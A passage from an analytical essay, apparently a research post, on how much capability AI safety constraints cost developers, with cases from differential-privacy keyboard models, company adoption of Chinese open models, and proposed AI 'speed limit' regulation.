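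Their first conclusion is that, if the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. This is because multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). For example, if α = β = 0.5 and a developer with a 90 percent chance of safety quadruples both kinds of spending, that chance falls to 82 percent at θ = 2 and rises to 93 percent at θ = 0.5.

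The threshold α/β also determines whether the compute penalty grows or shrinks. To keep s constant, X_s has to grow as X_p^(θβ/α), which is faster than X_p whenever θ exceeds α/β. So in this model, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous in exactly the cases where the lag from a fixed safety standard would grow with scale.

The second conclusion supports using a lead to work on safety. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can instead lower that chance. Jensen and colleagues note that the result may not hold if developers value performance for its own sake as well as for winning.

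Making the race closer can also reduce safety. When one developer is more productive and θ is fairly high, subsidising the leader is safer than subsidising the laggard, because a close race pushes both to neglect safety. At still higher values of θ, giving no subsidy is safest. Subsidising the more careful developer can reduce safety too. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise a developer who believes safety is hard to achieve when its rival believes safety is very easy, but the same subsidy often reduces safety when their beliefs differ only somewhat.

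The developers in this model make one decision and cannot leave the race. Their chance of winning depends only on performance, so a cheaper or more trustworthy product gains them nothing, although real customers do not always choose on performance alone.

### What companies choose

Many American companies use open models even though the best ones trail the closed frontier by about four months on Epoch AI's general index. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated why and reported in November 2026 that companies adopt Chinese open models because they are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems".

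IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from the investigation. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. Neither company has paid the models' developers anything. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot.

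DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. This supports Leike's point that switching is easy. DoorDash kept its models for those uses even though it could have switched to ones closer to the frontier at any time.

But these companies accepted the lag in return for a lower price. A safety constraint usually takes extra compute, so a developer that adds one may have to charge more for a weaker model. The committees also do not consider the open models safer. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The evidence shows that many customers do not need the newest capability, but not that they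 would give up any capability for safety.

Phone keyboards are a better test because the developer did accept a safety constraint. Google's Gboard uses small language models to predict the next word, and some of them learn from what people type. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* describes the 2023 version of the system, in which phones computed the training updates and Google added differential privacy. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* later reported that every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a privacy guarantee, and that Google had replaced all the older models without one. The models first learn from public web text, which the guarantee does not cover.

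Google has since reduced the performance loss. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted data to secure hardware that can run only programs published in advance. The old system had to work with whichever phones were available. The new one collects the data first, so it can use each phone's data equally often and space the uses as far apart as possible, which improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Its models train faster and are more accurate than the old system's, with smaller privacy budgets.

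### What separates adoption from rejection

A simple inequality captures most of the difference between these cases. A developer gains from a constraint if

D + s · H > T

T is the revenue the developer loses plus the extra expense it incurs because of the constraint. H is the harm the constraint prevents, s is the share of that harm the developer would otherwise bear, and D is the value of anything the constraint makes possible, such as the use of new data.

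T is small when the task doesn't need a frontier model. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim et al., 2025) compared a new language model for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard with the one in use. The new model did clearly better in laboratory tests but made only a small difference to real users' typing errors, because the keyboard also learns each person's habits, and after a while this outweighs the general model. A modest lag in the general model would be just as hard to notice. A security team looking for software flaws before attackers find them has much more to lose from a lag of a few months.

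The share s depends on who suffers the harm. A leak of customers' typing would quickly damage a keyboard maker's reputation, but the victims of an attack carried out with an open model may have no connection to its developer or to the companies that use it for customer support. Suppose a constraint costs a developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm, nearly all of it to strangers. If the developer would have borne 10 percent of that harm, the constraint saves it only $5 million, and it will probably refuse. If courts made it pay for half, the constraint would save it $25 million, and it would accept.

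Whether adversarial training makes sense depends on how common attacks are. The best robust classifier on CIFAR-10 makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary one only if attackers alter more than about 7 percent of the images. An app that sorts holiday photographs will probably never face attacks at that rate, so its maker has little reason to accept lower accuracy on unaltered images. A filter for banned images might, because people have a reason to alter images to get them past it.

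D can be large enough to make the net cost negative. Privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had limited Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard to typing data from 2018 or earlier, so its models handled recent language poorly. Differential privacy allowed Microsoft to train on newer data. The table below gives the share of next words the new model predicted correctly, with and without privacy protection at a target ε of 14.

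| Users in the typing data | Without privacy | With privacy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 17.05% | 16.31% | 0.74 points |
| 6.8 million | 17.27% | 17.17% | 0.10 points |

With the larger dataset, the private model is only 0.10 points worse than its unconstrained counterpart. But the privacy rules prohibited training a non-private model on recent typing, so Microsoft's alternative was a model trained on data about six years old. If that model would have scored below 17.17 percent, private training improved the product. A lag measured against the unconstrained counterpart would still count the constraint as a loss, because it measures how much performance the privacy method loses. A developer deciding whether to adopt the method needs to compare it with the best model they are allowed to build.

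Reputation can add to D as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's safety practices attract staff and customers and its rivals then copy them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in it, though he is an interested party. He also accepts that commercial competition creates a very real race to the bottom.

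### Years compared with other units

VaultGemma shows how much the choice of unit affects the message.

| Unit | VaultGemma's loss | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark points | 14 points below Gemma 3 1B, averaged over seven tests | How much 14 points matters to users |
| Years | About 6 | Money, and differences between tasks |
| Training compute | About 1,000 times as much for equal ability | Whether anyone would pay for it |
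| Running cost | About the same as Gemma 3 1B | The lost ability |

Years are the easiest of these measures to picture. Most people have no sense of what a thousandfold compute penalty means, but many remember roughly what AI could do six years ago. Years make very different systems comparable, and they are the natural unit for a developer or government that wants to know whether it can adopt a constraint and stay ahead.

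A lag measured in years gives buyers little information about prices. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise. Models that were months behind had become good enough to put pressure on the leaders' prices. A buyer who knew only the length of the lag could not have predicted this. For a company choosing a model for customer support, the price per answer and the model's score on the company's own support cases are more useful than the lag in years.

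A single lag figure also hides differences between skills, which matters when governments treat it as a safety margin. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. Among other evidence, it cites an American developer's report that the newest open model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, released five months earlier. A government that relied on a general index could have too little time to prepare in cybersecurity, where it needs that time most.

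Measuring the lag in years can also hide improvement. The lag of private image classifiers trained without public photographs did not shrink between 2020 and 2023, even though their error rate on CIFAR-10 fell by more than half. The error rate is the better guide for a hospital deciding whether to use one.

None of the four units measures the benefit of a constraint. VaultGemma's constraint caused a six-year lag, but it sets a formal limit on what anyone can learn about a single training sequence. Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro caused a lag of less than a month but may have added very little safety. Ranking the two constraints by lag alone would favour the one with weaker evidence of benefit.

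### Rules that bind every competitor

A rule that applies to all developers changes T, because customers can't escape the constraint by switching and no company falls behind the others. Users still lose some capability, since every company is behind where it would have been without the rule.

The rule also has to cover every serious competitor. If an American law caused a lag of more than four months for American developers but did not apply to foreign ones, the best open models, many of them Chinese, would take the lead, other things equal. At g = 10, a compute penalty above 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, would cause a lag that long. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

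His November 2026 essay proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wider control over the pace of progress. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The difference fits the competition argument, since a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

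This wait slows progress at the frontier but doesn't create a capability lag, because the model loses no ability. Customers could use the model in the meantime, since the wait covers only AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a published model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new frontier model, but research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates depend heavily on the underlying forecast, and both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might bring.

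If such rules did slow the frontier, they would lengthen both the lag a constraint causes and the lead a developer has over its competitors. The measured lag in years would be longer for every constraint, but developers could adopt the same constraints as before without losing their lead.

Critics on both sides object to the plan. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate and has argued for stopping altogether. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by making it hard for new companies to compete.

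In September, Sacks told the leading companies that they were free to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval. In the inequality, liability raises s, while a common rule lowers T. Liability leaves each company free to choose its own safeguards, but it works poorly for harms that are hard to trace to one model or too large for any company to pay for.

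The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators could burden small companies more, since they have less revenue to pay for them. A waiting period that covers only frontier models, as Anthropic's does, would mainly slow the leading companies and give the others time to catch up.
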